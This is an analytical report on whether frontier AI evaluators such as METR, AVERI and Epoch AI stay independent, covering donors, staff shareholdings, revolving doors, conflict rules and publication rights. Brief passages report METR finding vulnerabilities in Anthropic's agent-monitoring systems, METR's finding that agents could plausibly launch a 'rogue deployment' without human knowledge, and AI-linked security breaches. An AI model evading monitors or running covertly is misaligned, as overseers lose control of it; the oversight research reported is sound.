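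Coefficient's share of all AI safety funding is nearly as uncertain. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, puts Coefficient's AI safety grants since 2017 at $336 million, or 30% to 40% of tracked funding. Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy* gives the same total for grants since 2014 but calls it about 60% of external funding. The total looks out of date, because Coefficient's technical safety team alone gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, which together would be three-fifths of it. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* also gives $336 million as Coefficient's spending on all causes since 2011, which cannot be right, because Coefficient directed three times as much last year.

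Whichever total is correct, it covers all AI safety work, and grants to evaluators are only part of it. Coefficient has acknowledged holding "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding", as quoted in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder.

Coefficient also has a personal tie to Anthropic through Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. He has disclosed the marriage. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced Coefficient's grants, but criticizes the lack of any mechanism to prevent such influence. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" in *Coefficient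 Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

A former leader's marriage is weaker evidence of influence than a current leader's would be. It still belongs in a disclosure, because an informed outsider reading a Coefficient grantee's favourable report on Anthropic would want to know about it.

### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has a better-documented stake. He led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes him as an observer on the company's board. Anthropic's announcement of the round also named Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as investors.

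Tallinn backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to donors and has directed about $150 million since 2019. An evaluator that thanks the fund for a "recommendation" has usually received the money from one of those donors, and the buyer should find out whether it was Tallinn. In an online discussion of his Anthropic investment, Tallinn said his policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He added that his giving is limited because such shares are hard to sell. By this account, his donations depend on whether he can sell his AI shares, and at what price.

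SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices, has made harsh judgements despite such a tie. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn is its main funder, that an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board, and that it publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first among the twelve companies it rates, but it has also lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Outsiders cannot tell from the funding alone whether Anthropic deserves first place, but they can check the scoring because SaferAI publishes its 65 criteria.

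### Gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's staff could soon become much larger donors than Tallinn. All seven of its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer estimates that the pledges would be worth about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, more than five times what Coefficient has ever given away. The pledges name no recipients and are not legally binding.

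Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold roughly $370 billion in combined philanthropic assets, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. If they paid out 10% a year, they would give about $37 billion annually. The projection depends on both companies' planned stock market listings, and most of the money would go to causes other than AI. But evaluators' budgets are so small that 0.2% of one year's giving would exceed METR's recent $71 million in commitments.

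Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, wrote that many employees are socially part of the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" to possible reviewers. A donation from an employee is not obviously a financial interest in the employer, so a reviewer might satisfy the policy even if Anthropic's staff supplied most of its budget. The Illinois Act has a similar gap. Many small gifts are easier to overlook than one corporate cheque, so a buyer should ask reviewers for the total they receive from each developer's staff.

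### METR's donors and rules

METR lists its main supporters on its website but gives no dates or amounts. They include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from its contract with the European AI Office.

Coefficient Giving is not among the donors METR names. Claims that it funds METR may rest on weaker connections. In 2022 Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave about $1.5 million to METR's predecessor, a team inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that left at the end of 2023. In its letter, Coefficient also calls METR and another group "an excellent home" for the kind of research that some of Coefficient's former staff do. It adds that it can support such work "in some cases", but doesn't specify that METR is one of them. METR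 also thanks "many others" it doesn't name, so a buyer who needs certainty would need written confirmation.

Money from early Anthropic investors may still reach METR by other routes. One possible route is Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, though it is unclear whether he kept his Anthropic shares. METR also lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so some of its money could come from Tallinn. Its supporters include pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. Longterm Wiki seems to describe Longview as funded mainly by Coefficient, but that may refer to Longview's running costs rather than its pooled funds.

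METR's first large grant also came from a collaborative fund. The Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED, raised about $38 million for a joint project between METR and the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). A buyer would need the donors' names to trace that money further.

METR refuses money from AI companies and has tightened its rule on donations from their employees. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. In March 2026, METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies' executives and from people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that it had generally been stricter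 in practice. It now refuses any donation made "by or at the direction of" a frontier developer's employee.

METR's current rule is among the clearest in the field, but its wording leaves some cases open. It does not mention former employees who kept their shares, or employees' spouses. An Anthropic engineer could also give to a pooled fund whose managers then chose to support METR, and the gift would arguably not be at the engineer's direction. Transformer expects Anthropic's staff to donate to Longview and the Astralis Foundation, which METR lists as supporters. METR's *Why donate?* recommends giving through the website every.org, which passes donations on in batches. The rule works there only if METR learns the donors' names or the donors follow it themselves.

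METR also uses free tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon for its own research and engineering. It would otherwise have to buy tokens with some of its donations, so the record of free credits that a buyer requests should include the free tokens.

METR's $71 million in commitments should make it much harder for any one donor to put pressure on it, but only if the money comes from several unconnected donors. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of three main lines of work in 2026, or about $15 million in total. The new commitments are nearly five times that amount, but they are promises that may cover several years. A buyer could judge METR's independence better from the names and shares of its five largest donors than from the total.

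### AVERI and Epoch AI

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AVERI is a think tank that tries to work out how to make outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal", as Brundage puts it in *The Launch of AVERI*. He is also the lead author of the paper that proposed the AI Assurance Levels.

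AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to fund 14 staff for two years. Its donors include Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures, the policy nonprofit Fathom, and the AI Underwriting Company, according to AllMind AI's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Employees of AI companies also donated. Brundage told reporters that these employees "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability, The Decoder reports.

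AVERI accepts credits for using developers' models but no cash from the developers themselves, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). METR has the same policy on company money and free access, but it refuses gifts from developers' staff, which AVERI has accepted.

Brundage's argument for taking staff money is partly convincing. An employee who pays for outside scrutiny of their employer may want it to be tough, and AVERI studies auditing without signing opinions on particular companies. But AVERI is helping to write standards that auditors of every developer might use, and an employee with shares could sincerely want audits and still prefer standards that their own company already meets. Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company promote or could profit from a larger market for AI assurance, so their money is more likely to make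 AVERI too enthusiastic about audits than too gentle with developers. If AVERI ever audited a developer, it would need a rule like METR's.

Epoch AI's *Funders* makes tracing much easier, because it gives the date and size of every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient has given Epoch:

- $70,000 in March 2025
- $8.5 million in April 2025
- $2.74 million in March 2026, for tracking data centres
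- $600,000 in July 2026, for computing
- $22.7 million in October 2026, for general support

These direct grants add up to $34.6 million. A buyer could work out how much Epoch depends on Coefficient by dividing each year's grants by the income in Epoch's tax return, although the 2026 return will not be available for some time. Epoch also accepts money from AI developers, including from OpenAI for its work on FrontierMath. It is the most financially entangled of the three organisations, but an outsider can measure its ties to Coefficient better than METR's or AVERI's ties to their donors.

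### What happens if a donor's shares fall

Suppose an evaluator has a yearly budget of $10 million, and one donor supplies $4 million of it. The donor has $1 billion, half of it in one developer's shares. If those shares lose half their value, the donor's assets fall from $1 billion to $750 million, or by 25%. If grants track assets, the grant falls from $4 million to $3 million and the evaluator's budget falls by 10%. More generally:

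fall in budget = donor's share of the budget × developer's share of the donor's assets × fall in the share price

| Case | Donor's share of budget | Developer's share of donor's assets | Fall in share price | Fall in budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Donor supplies half as much | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Two such donors | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Small holding in the developer | 40% | 6% | 50% | 1.2% |
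| Near-collapse of the developer | 40% | 50% | 90% | 18% |
| Slight fall after a harsh report | 40% | 50% | 1% | 0.2% |

The last row matters most for the evaluator's judgement. A harsh report that took 1% off the developer's share price would cost the evaluator 0.2% of its budget, or $20,000, and few people would compromise a report to avoid that. If the report annoyed the donor enough to end the grant, the evaluator would lose 40% of its budget. The need to keep the donor's goodwill is therefore a much stronger pressure than the share price.

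Grants also don't track assets closely from year to year. Good Ventures' total assets fell by about 9% in the year to June 2022, according to ProPublica, while its charitable payments doubled from $168 million to $344 million. The following year its assets rose by 47% and its payments fell slightly. A foundation can spread a loss over many years or cut other causes first. The calculation is more realistic for a donor like Tallinn, who has to sell shares before he can give the money away.

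A cap on each donor's share would limit the damage in either case. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was once part of the same organisation as Open Philanthropy, limits support from Coefficient and Good Ventures to 20% of its operating expenses (GiveWell, 2017). An AI evaluator with the same cap would lose at most a fifth of its budget if the donor left.

### Whether shared funders make evaluators lenient

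Critics worry that money for scrutinising AI companies will depend on those companies' success. TNW argues that if AI shares fall, budgets for auditing AI will shrink just as the need for audits grows. Coefficient acknowledged some exposure when it announced $1 billion for GiveWell in July 2026, writing that much of its expected future funding "depends on the valuations of some extremely volatile assets", as quoted in *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. TNW is probably right about budgets, but the need for audits would grow only in some crashes, such as one that followed an AI disaster. It might not grow if a crash forced developers to train fewer models.

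*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a March 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more fundamental objection. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many people in AI safety belong to it. According to the essay, EA sent people to work at AI companies, some of them became rich, and their donations will now support the organisations that oversee those companies. The essay argues that evaluators can be made lenient without anyone ordering it, because donors prefer groups whose work fits with Anthropic's continued operation, and groups that want the company to stop find less money. It considers an evaluator captured once dependence on a donor weakens its ability to publish findings that threaten the donor's interests, even if it has had no such findings to publish.

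One funder can matter a great deal to a nonprofit like Redwood Research. Redwood's revenue was $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which also lists about $25 million in past grants from Open Philanthropy. Redwood kept operating on its reserves, and in November 2025 Coefficient awarded it $36.6 million. Charities often record multi-year grants all at once, so the drop in revenue does not prove that a donor was displeased. But a group with such uneven income would find it hard to replace its main donor.

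Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers investigated the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI. METR does not list Coefficient as a donor, but Redwood depended on its funding. OpenAI was a competitor of Anthropic, so a donor with Anthropic shares might gain from harsh findings about OpenAI. A shared funder can therefore make an evaluator too strict as well as too lenient, and a buyer should also check donors' stakes in the developer's main competitors.

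One good reply to the critics is that donors do not normally see a report before publication, so they cannot ask for changes. Developers, by contrast, often review drafts for confidential information. A buyer can ask whether any grant agreement gives the donor a right to see drafts. Another reply is that evaluators have published unwelcome findings. In March 2026, after three weeks of trying to defeat Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, a METR researcher reported several new vulnerabilities in them. Two months later, METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

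These findings show that METR is willing to embarrass the companies it works with. They are weaker evidence about the effects of shared funders in general, because METR is unusually careful about donations. Readers also cannot tell from published criticism how many findings an evaluator softened or how many projects never found a donor.

Defenders add that funding sources are becoming more varied. Coefficient more than doubled its funding from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, and METR has support from governments and from foundations with no obvious stake in AI. But Coefficient is, in Smith's words, "a favorite of Anthropic executives". If its new donors are mostly Anthropic staff, it will have more donors but depend more on one company. Similarly, having many donors does little to diversify an evaluator's funding if they all hold Anthropic shares.

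Financial accounts are less useful for answering the critics' concern about a shared outlook. Transformer notes that many people at the organisations that monitor Anthropic share a worldview with its employees. They could be honest about Anthropic and still agree with it about which dangers deserve attention. This may be one reason evaluators have much more expertise in loss of control than in users' emotional dependence on chatbots. Donors from outside the network would help, but there are few so far. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that even the US National Science Foundation's $10.9 million AI safety programme was a partnership with Open Philanthropy.

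Common funders probably affect the wording of any one report less than a paying client does, but they have more influence over which evaluators survive and what those evaluators study. The essay on the EA Forum offers some tests of this. It predicts that, if its concern is justified, money from Anthropic shares will supply more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits within five years. It also predicts that groups recommending binding limits on AI development will grow more slowly than the rest. Finally, it predicts that METR will grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic unless it finds substantial government or other non-industry money. METR's $71 million does not fit easily with the last prediction, though it may be the kind of non-industry money for which the prediction makes an exception.

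A buyer of a single audit can treat donors with a stake in the developer much like clients. The buyer should add up their gifts and compare the total with the 10% or 15% limits that accountants use for fees. An evaluator above the limit should name the donors and the amounts in its report. The total will be incomplete when gifts come through pooled funds, because fund managers may refuse to identify contributors. The managers could still disclose what share of the fund came from the developer's investors and its current or former staff.

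## Checking auditors' staff: shares, past jobs and next jobs

An auditor that takes no money from a developer or its investors can still send staff who used to work for the developer, own its shares or hope to join it. Such staff are hard to avoid because many people who can judge a frontier model learned how at a company that builds one. In the example worked below, six members of a ten-person team once worked for the developer, and three of those six still own its shares. A ban on shares leaves seven of the ten, and adding a one-year cooling-off period leaves six. State laws are looser than these rules. California lets an individual auditor accept a job with the developer the day after the audit ends, and neither California's law nor Illinois's clearly covers shares owned by individual team members.

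### Why developers can outbid auditors

Nearly 70% of new AI PhD graduates go straight into the private sector, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). The share who join frontier developers is smaller, since the private sector also includes banks, start-ups and for-profit evaluators. Hatheway, like Freedman and Hadfield, thinks most of the relevant experts work for the companies that build frontier systems, but gives no count.

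Pay explains much of the pattern. Renbarger and Weber (2026), in *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*, reported in January that even companies building products on top of other firms' models were making eight-figure offers. According to unnamed sources, one of them, the programming-tool company Cursor, attracted an intern with a $20 million package. That would pay for 20 audits at $1 million each, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for moderate assurance. The intern is an extreme case, but OpenAI also won back three researchers that month from Thinking Machines, a start-up that had raised $2 billion and that two of them had co-founded. A nonprofit evaluator would find it even harder to match such offers.

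METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" and matches employees' retirement contributions up to 8% of salary. Base salary leaves out shares, which can be worth far more. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*), so an employee's 0.001% stake would be worth about $8.5 million. Nonprofits and governments have no shares to offer. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but small compared with a stake of that size.

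The pay gap can bias an audit even if nobody changes jobs. A researcher who knows the developer could one day hire them at a much higher salary has a reason not to annoy it. The people who can best afford to work for a nonprofit salary presumably include those who have already made money from a developer's shares.

Evaluators can also recruit from outside AI companies. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes hiring researchers from top doctoral programmes and giving permanent jobs to some of its best infrastructure contractors. Such recruits may have no ties to a developer, but they may also never have seen how one trains a model. An auditor that hired only new graduates would therefore give up some skill to gain independence.

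### Moves between developers, evaluators and governments

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of how many people move between these organisations, or in which direction. In most documented cases, people moved from developers to evaluators. Elizabeth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and Miles Brundage worked there before launching AVERI. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, came from DeepMind, where he had founded the team that studies the inner workings of models. Nick Cammarata, another Goodfire researcher, came from OpenAI.

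Funders and governments draw on the same pool of people as auditors and AI companies. Holden Karnofsky went from the funder Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists Michael Chen under METR, and *Michael Chen*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, describes him as an adviser to California's Office of Emergency Services on subjects including serious safety incidents and sabotage by AI agents. California benefits from this kind of advice, but it would need a different adviser in a dispute over METR's findings.

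The shortage of examples of staff moving from evaluators to developers is weak evidence that such moves are rare. An evaluator gains credibility by naming a recruit's famous former employer, but it has little reason to announce that a researcher has left to join the company they were testing. A regulator could easily fill this gap by asking each auditor for a yearly list of staff who left to join a developer, with the date each person last worked on an audit of that developer.

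### When a developer tries to buy the evaluator

A developer can also hire an evaluator's staff all at once by buying the company. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire during the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was trying to understand how its models had caused security breaches. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, a former OpenAI employee, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

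OpenAI and Goodfire did not agree on a sale. According to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a summary of the reporting by the Chinese technology site IT之家, a senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. Investors had valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February. Goodfire's managers thought it might be worth more in the long run as an independent company selling to several developers. In November, Goodfire became one of the four organisations working inside OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks its role there looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

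The failed purchase shows that an evaluator's staff can gain a lot from a developer's goodwill even if they own none of its shares. Suppose an employee owns 0.1% of an evaluator worth $1.25 billion. That holding is worth $1.25 million, but it would be worth $5 million if a developer bought the evaluator for $5 billion. Anyone who hopes for such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with every company rich enough to make one. Anyone buying an audit from a for-profit firm should therefore ask whether the firm has discussed a sale or an investment with the developer in the past two or three years, and who would have profited.

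Anthropic has a stake in Goodfire too. It invested $1 million in 2025, which IT之家 describes as its first direct investment in another start-up. The sum is tiny for Anthropic, but the Illinois ban on financial interests between developer and auditor applies to any amount. On a plain reading, Goodfire could not sign Anthropic's yearly audit until Anthropic sold its shares. However, the Act does not prevent Goodfire from auditing OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor.

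### Why former employees can't always sell

Auditors' staff who own shares in an AI company can sell them, but this may take years if the company is private. Barnes sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work, and wrote that she would have done so sooner if she had not had to wait for occasional opportunities to sell. OpenAI did not let her donate the shares, put them in a charitable fund or give them to another employee. In September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of their eventual value.

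A pledge like that removes most of the personal gain. If a harsh report lowered the share price by 1%, someone with $8.5 million in shares would lose $85,000, or $17,000 after pledging 80% to charity. The same fall cost the donor-funded evaluator in the earlier example only $20,000, so an unpledged personal holding is the more serious problem. The pledge doesn't remove the conflict completely, because the shareholder may care a great deal about the charity.

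A private developer can also influence when former staff may sell their shares, which gives it some power over them. Barnes writes that she is fairly sure it never occurred to her that OpenAI might take back her shares or prevent a sale. Others might worry more, particularly if the shares were most of their savings.

Shares in OpenAI and Anthropic should soon become easier to sell. Ziady reports that both companies were preparing stock market listings in July 2026. Former employees of a listed company can normally sell on any trading day once the restrictions that usually follow a listing have expired. A regulator could then require auditors to sell within a fixed number of days. Until then, an auditor can ask new recruits to agree in writing to sell as soon as they can, and keep them off audits of the developer whose shares they hold until they do.

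Stock market listings by AI developers will make indirect holdings more common, because index funds will buy the shares. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors can hold a stake through a fund, or through a company that owns part of a developer. They suggest adapting the guidance other professions use for such investments. Holding a broad fund with 1% of its assets in the developer hardly matters, but holding a fund of five AI companies is closer to owning the shares directly.

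### Comparing the rules

METR, Apollo Research, state legislators and Brundage and colleagues have each dealt with part of the problem.

| Rule | Shares in the developer | Past job with the developer | Next job with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's policy, in summary | Mitigate conflicts where possible; disclose the rest in the report | The same | The same |
| Apollo Research's norms | Anyone with a financial interest stays off that evaluation | No published rule | No published rule |
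| Illinois Act | No financial interest between the two parties; report lists staff conflicts | Disclosure, if it is a conflict | No rule |
| California AB 1405 | No interest that could be expected to impair independence | 12 months off the team, if the job was relevant to the audit | No seeking or accepting a job during the audit |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | None for the lead auditor; others disclose | Cooling-off period of unspecified length | Cooling-off period of unspecified length |

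METR says its highest priority is accurate, impartial assessments. The summary of its policy gives no fixed limits, so METR can decide each case on its merits, but this also leaves it to judge its own staff. Buyers can check the full policy, which is published separately, for the size of holding that keeps a researcher off a project and for any waiting period. Disclosing a conflict in the report itself is valuable because readers see it next to the findings it might have affected.

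Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets a firmer rule on shares. Apollo removes from an evaluation anyone it considers to have a financial interest in the company being evaluated. It also refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. The norms do not mention past or future jobs, so a researcher who left OpenAI last month and owned none of its shares could apparently join the Apollo team evaluating OpenAI.

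California's rule on past jobs applies only if the job involved the subject of the audit. A salesperson who left the developer last week could join an audit of its safety testing, but an engineer who ran those tests would have to wait until a year had passed. This limit makes sense if the aim is to stop people from reviewing their own work, but it does little about former employees' friendships at the developer or the shares they still hold in it.

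California legislators replaced a clear rule on auditors' shareholdings with a vaguer one. A 2025 draft of AB 1405 prohibited an audit if the auditor had any financial interest in the client apart from its fee, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The enacted version prohibits only interests that could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. It also refers only to interests that "the auditor" has, and defines an auditor as a person, partnership or corporation, according to the text that CalMatters publishes. A regulator would probably count a lead auditor's large shareholding, but it is less certain that an engineer's smaller one would count. The agency that runs the registry could fix this without another law, because AB 1405 allows it to adopt further standards on independence.

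Brundage and colleagues start from the principle, shared with financial auditing, that individuals should have no direct financial stake in companies they assess. They relax it for everyone except the lead auditor, because so many frontier AI experts own shares in developers that excluding them all could leave too few. If a long cooling-off period would also exclude too many experts, they would let recent employees join as subcontractors for narrow technical tasks. The auditor would have to justify and prominently disclose any such exception.

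This compromise gives too much weight to the lead auditor's title. The engineer who decides whether a test for deception was strong enough may affect the conclusion more than the person who signs it, and a lead without the relevant expertise would struggle to overrule that engineer. It would be safer to ban everyone who judges evidence from owning shares, and to let staff who do own shares explain systems or build tools under someone else's supervision.

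### A team of ten

Suppose an auditor proposes ten people for a four-month audit, a total of 40 person-months. Four of them have never worked for the developer and own none of its shares. The other six did work there that is relevant to the audit.

| Former employee | Left the developer | Still owns shares |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 months ago | Yes |
| B | 8 months ago | Yes |
| C | 10 months ago | No |
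| D | 18 months ago | Yes |
| E | 20 months ago | No |
| F | 4 years ago | No |

The next table shows who could take part under different rules and how long the remaining people would need to do the same amount of work.

| Rule | People left | Former employees among them | Shareholders among them | Months to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | 10 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| One-year cooling-off period only | 7 | 3 (D, E, F) | 1 (D) | 5.7 |
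| Share ban only | 7 | 3 (C, E, F) | 0 | 5.7 |
| Share ban and one-year cooling-off period | 6 | 2 (E, F) | 0 | 6.7 |
| Share ban and two-year cooling-off period | 5 | 1 (F) | 0 | 8 |
| No former employees at all | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Disclosure lets all ten people stay on the team, but a reader who learns that three of them own shares can do little except trust the report less. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, all ten might still take part, as long as the lead auditor was not A, B or D and the former employees who left most recently had narrow tasks.

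A one-year cooling-off period like California's would remove A, B and C from the team, while a share ban would remove A, B and D. D left long enough ago to satisfy the one-year rule but could still lose a lot of money if the audit went badly. If the share ban were already in place, adding the cooling-off period would remove only one more person, C. The two rules overlap because people who left recently have had fewer chances to sell their shares.

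This would change after a stock market listing. If A, B and D all sold their shares, the share ban would exclude nobody, and the one-year cooling-off period would exclude three people from the team rather than one. Regulators who adopt both rules now should expect the cooling-off period to end up excluding more people than the share ban.

A team of six, the size of METR's at Anthropic, can still do useful work. But in this example, an audit planned for four months would take nearly seven unless the auditor found replacements, and a longer delay could make the results out of date before anyone read them. Losing particular skills may matter more than the number of people lost. If only C understood how the developer records changes during training, the remaining six might take months to learn it.

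An auditor with several clients can also swap staff between teams, so that a former OpenAI engineer examines Anthropic and a former Anthropic engineer examines OpenAI. This works well for past jobs but less well for shares, because stakes in the developer's main competitors matter too, as they do with donors' holdings. The share ban should therefore cover those stakes.

### What happened when financial auditors joined their clients

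Accountants have worried for decades about auditors who leave to work for a client. In 2002, after the collapse of Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. It bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed American company if the company's chief executive or one of its top finance officers worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year.

Research on such moves gives mixed results. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found that companies with a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director made larger unexplained adjustments to their profits, which can be a sign of flattering accounts. These companies were also more likely to barely meet analysts' forecasts. *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found little sign that companies that had hired finance executives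 from their own auditor had worse accounts.

Both studies compare companies that chose whom to hire, so neither can show that the hiring caused any difference. They also measure the accounts, not whether an auditor went easy on a future employer. These findings are enough to justify a modest waiting period for senior auditors, but not a long one for everybody. The evidence may apply only loosely to AI. A former audit partner who runs a client's finances knows how the auditors will check them, but a developer may want an evaluator's engineer simply to build models. The main worry then is that the engineer went easy on the developer in the months before leaving.

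Copying the American rule would be risky because it penalizes the audit firm. A developer that disliked a strict auditor could offer one of its leaders a senior job, which would bar the whole firm from auditing the developer for a year. With few AI auditors, this could leave the developer with only lenient ones to choose from. The earlier version of AB 1405 avoided this problem by barring the individual from joining the client for 12 months.

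That version of the ban would also have deterred some people from audit work, particularly early in their careers. An engineer who could earn $1 million a year at a developer and $400,000 at an evaluator would have given up $600,000 by waiting a year to move. Legislators dropped the ban for everyone, though they could have kept it for people who led an audit or decided its conclusions and left junior staff free to move.

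### Whether former insiders know where to look

The best argument against strict rules is that former employees make better auditors. An outsider might accept a list of training runs that looks complete, but a former employee may know that the company keeps experimental runs in another system, that one team routinely gets exceptions, or that a particular monitor rarely works. Without that knowledge, an auditor might need months to think of the right question, and an audit at the lower assurance levels may last only weeks.

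But this knowledge goes out of date quickly, because a developer may replace much of its training software within a year or two. The insiders who know most are therefore those who left most recently, and they also have the closest ties to the developer. In the example, F has the smallest conflict of interest of the six but is probably the least useful as a guide.

Former employees may also be unable to say what they know. Barnes signed a general release with a non-disparagement clause when she left OpenAI. The company later told her informally that it would release her from the clause, which she had always assumed did not cover reasonable or factual criticism. She considers confidentiality agreements a bigger obstacle because they prohibit any criticism based on what an employee saw inside. She also describes informal pressures, such as a company becoming less keen to collaborate with a critic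 or making life harder for the critic's colleagues who still work there. Selling shares does not remove these restrictions and pressures, and some of them last longer than a one-year cooling-off period.

A buyer should therefore ask for the exit agreements of any audit team members who used to work for the developer, or a lawyer's summary if the agreements are confidential. The developer can waive in writing any clause that would stop them from using their knowledge in the audit. If it refuses, the auditor should say so in its report.

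An auditor can use much of what insiders know without letting them decide anything. With a written release from the developer, A and B could spend a week telling the team which records exist, which staff to interview and where they expect problems. They would then leave, and people with no shares in the developer or recent jobs there would collect and judge the evidence. The final report would name A and B as advisers and disclose their holdings. This would take two person-weeks and keep most of the benefit of their experience.

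The arrangement could become a pretence if the insiders still did the audit work and the lead auditor only signed it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their proposal for subcontractors, and cite research in financial auditing which found that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings. A buyer can also check time sheets. If A and B each recorded 300 hours on an audit for which they were only supposed to give briefings, the auditor has ignored the rule.

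## Securing access and the right to publish

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to work. The developer decides who comes in, what they see, what they may publish and whether they can return. METR has the strongest terms announced so far. Six of its researchers have nearly the same access as Anthropic employees, and Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Apollo Research has a narrower agreement with OpenAI. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Even an evaluator with good access may be unable to publish its evidence. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

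### How unpaid evaluators depend on developers

Johnson reports that Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, after hearing from evaluators who want developers to let them back in, asks what they avoid saying to keep their access and contracts. Evaluators that developers don't pay can face the same pressure. If Anthropic ended its agreement with METR, donations could still pay the six researchers, but nobody else could supply the records they study. METR also works inside OpenAI, so it would lose about half of its most privileged access if it fell out with either company.

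Evaluators also limit what their own staff say. Under the confidentiality rules METR described in February 2026, staff should not use non-public information to comment on developers, and should avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no lab is close to a certain capability. Even confirming that METR lacks access to something counts as a slip, because listeners could work out what it does have.

These rules make sense for an organisation that handles several competitors' secrets. But they mean that if METR's staff say nothing about a developer, that isn't evidence that it is behaving well, and the public may never learn that a developer refused to share something. An evaluator therefore needs an explicit right to report what it asked for and did not get.

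### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic and OpenAI both began by seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to Reuters. They feared that the findings could leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. On October 14, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. It is developing three tiers:

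- Evaluators in the bottom tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is here, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, and they can challenge the redactions in public.
- METR is alone in the top tier, which combines similar publication rights with access like an employee's.

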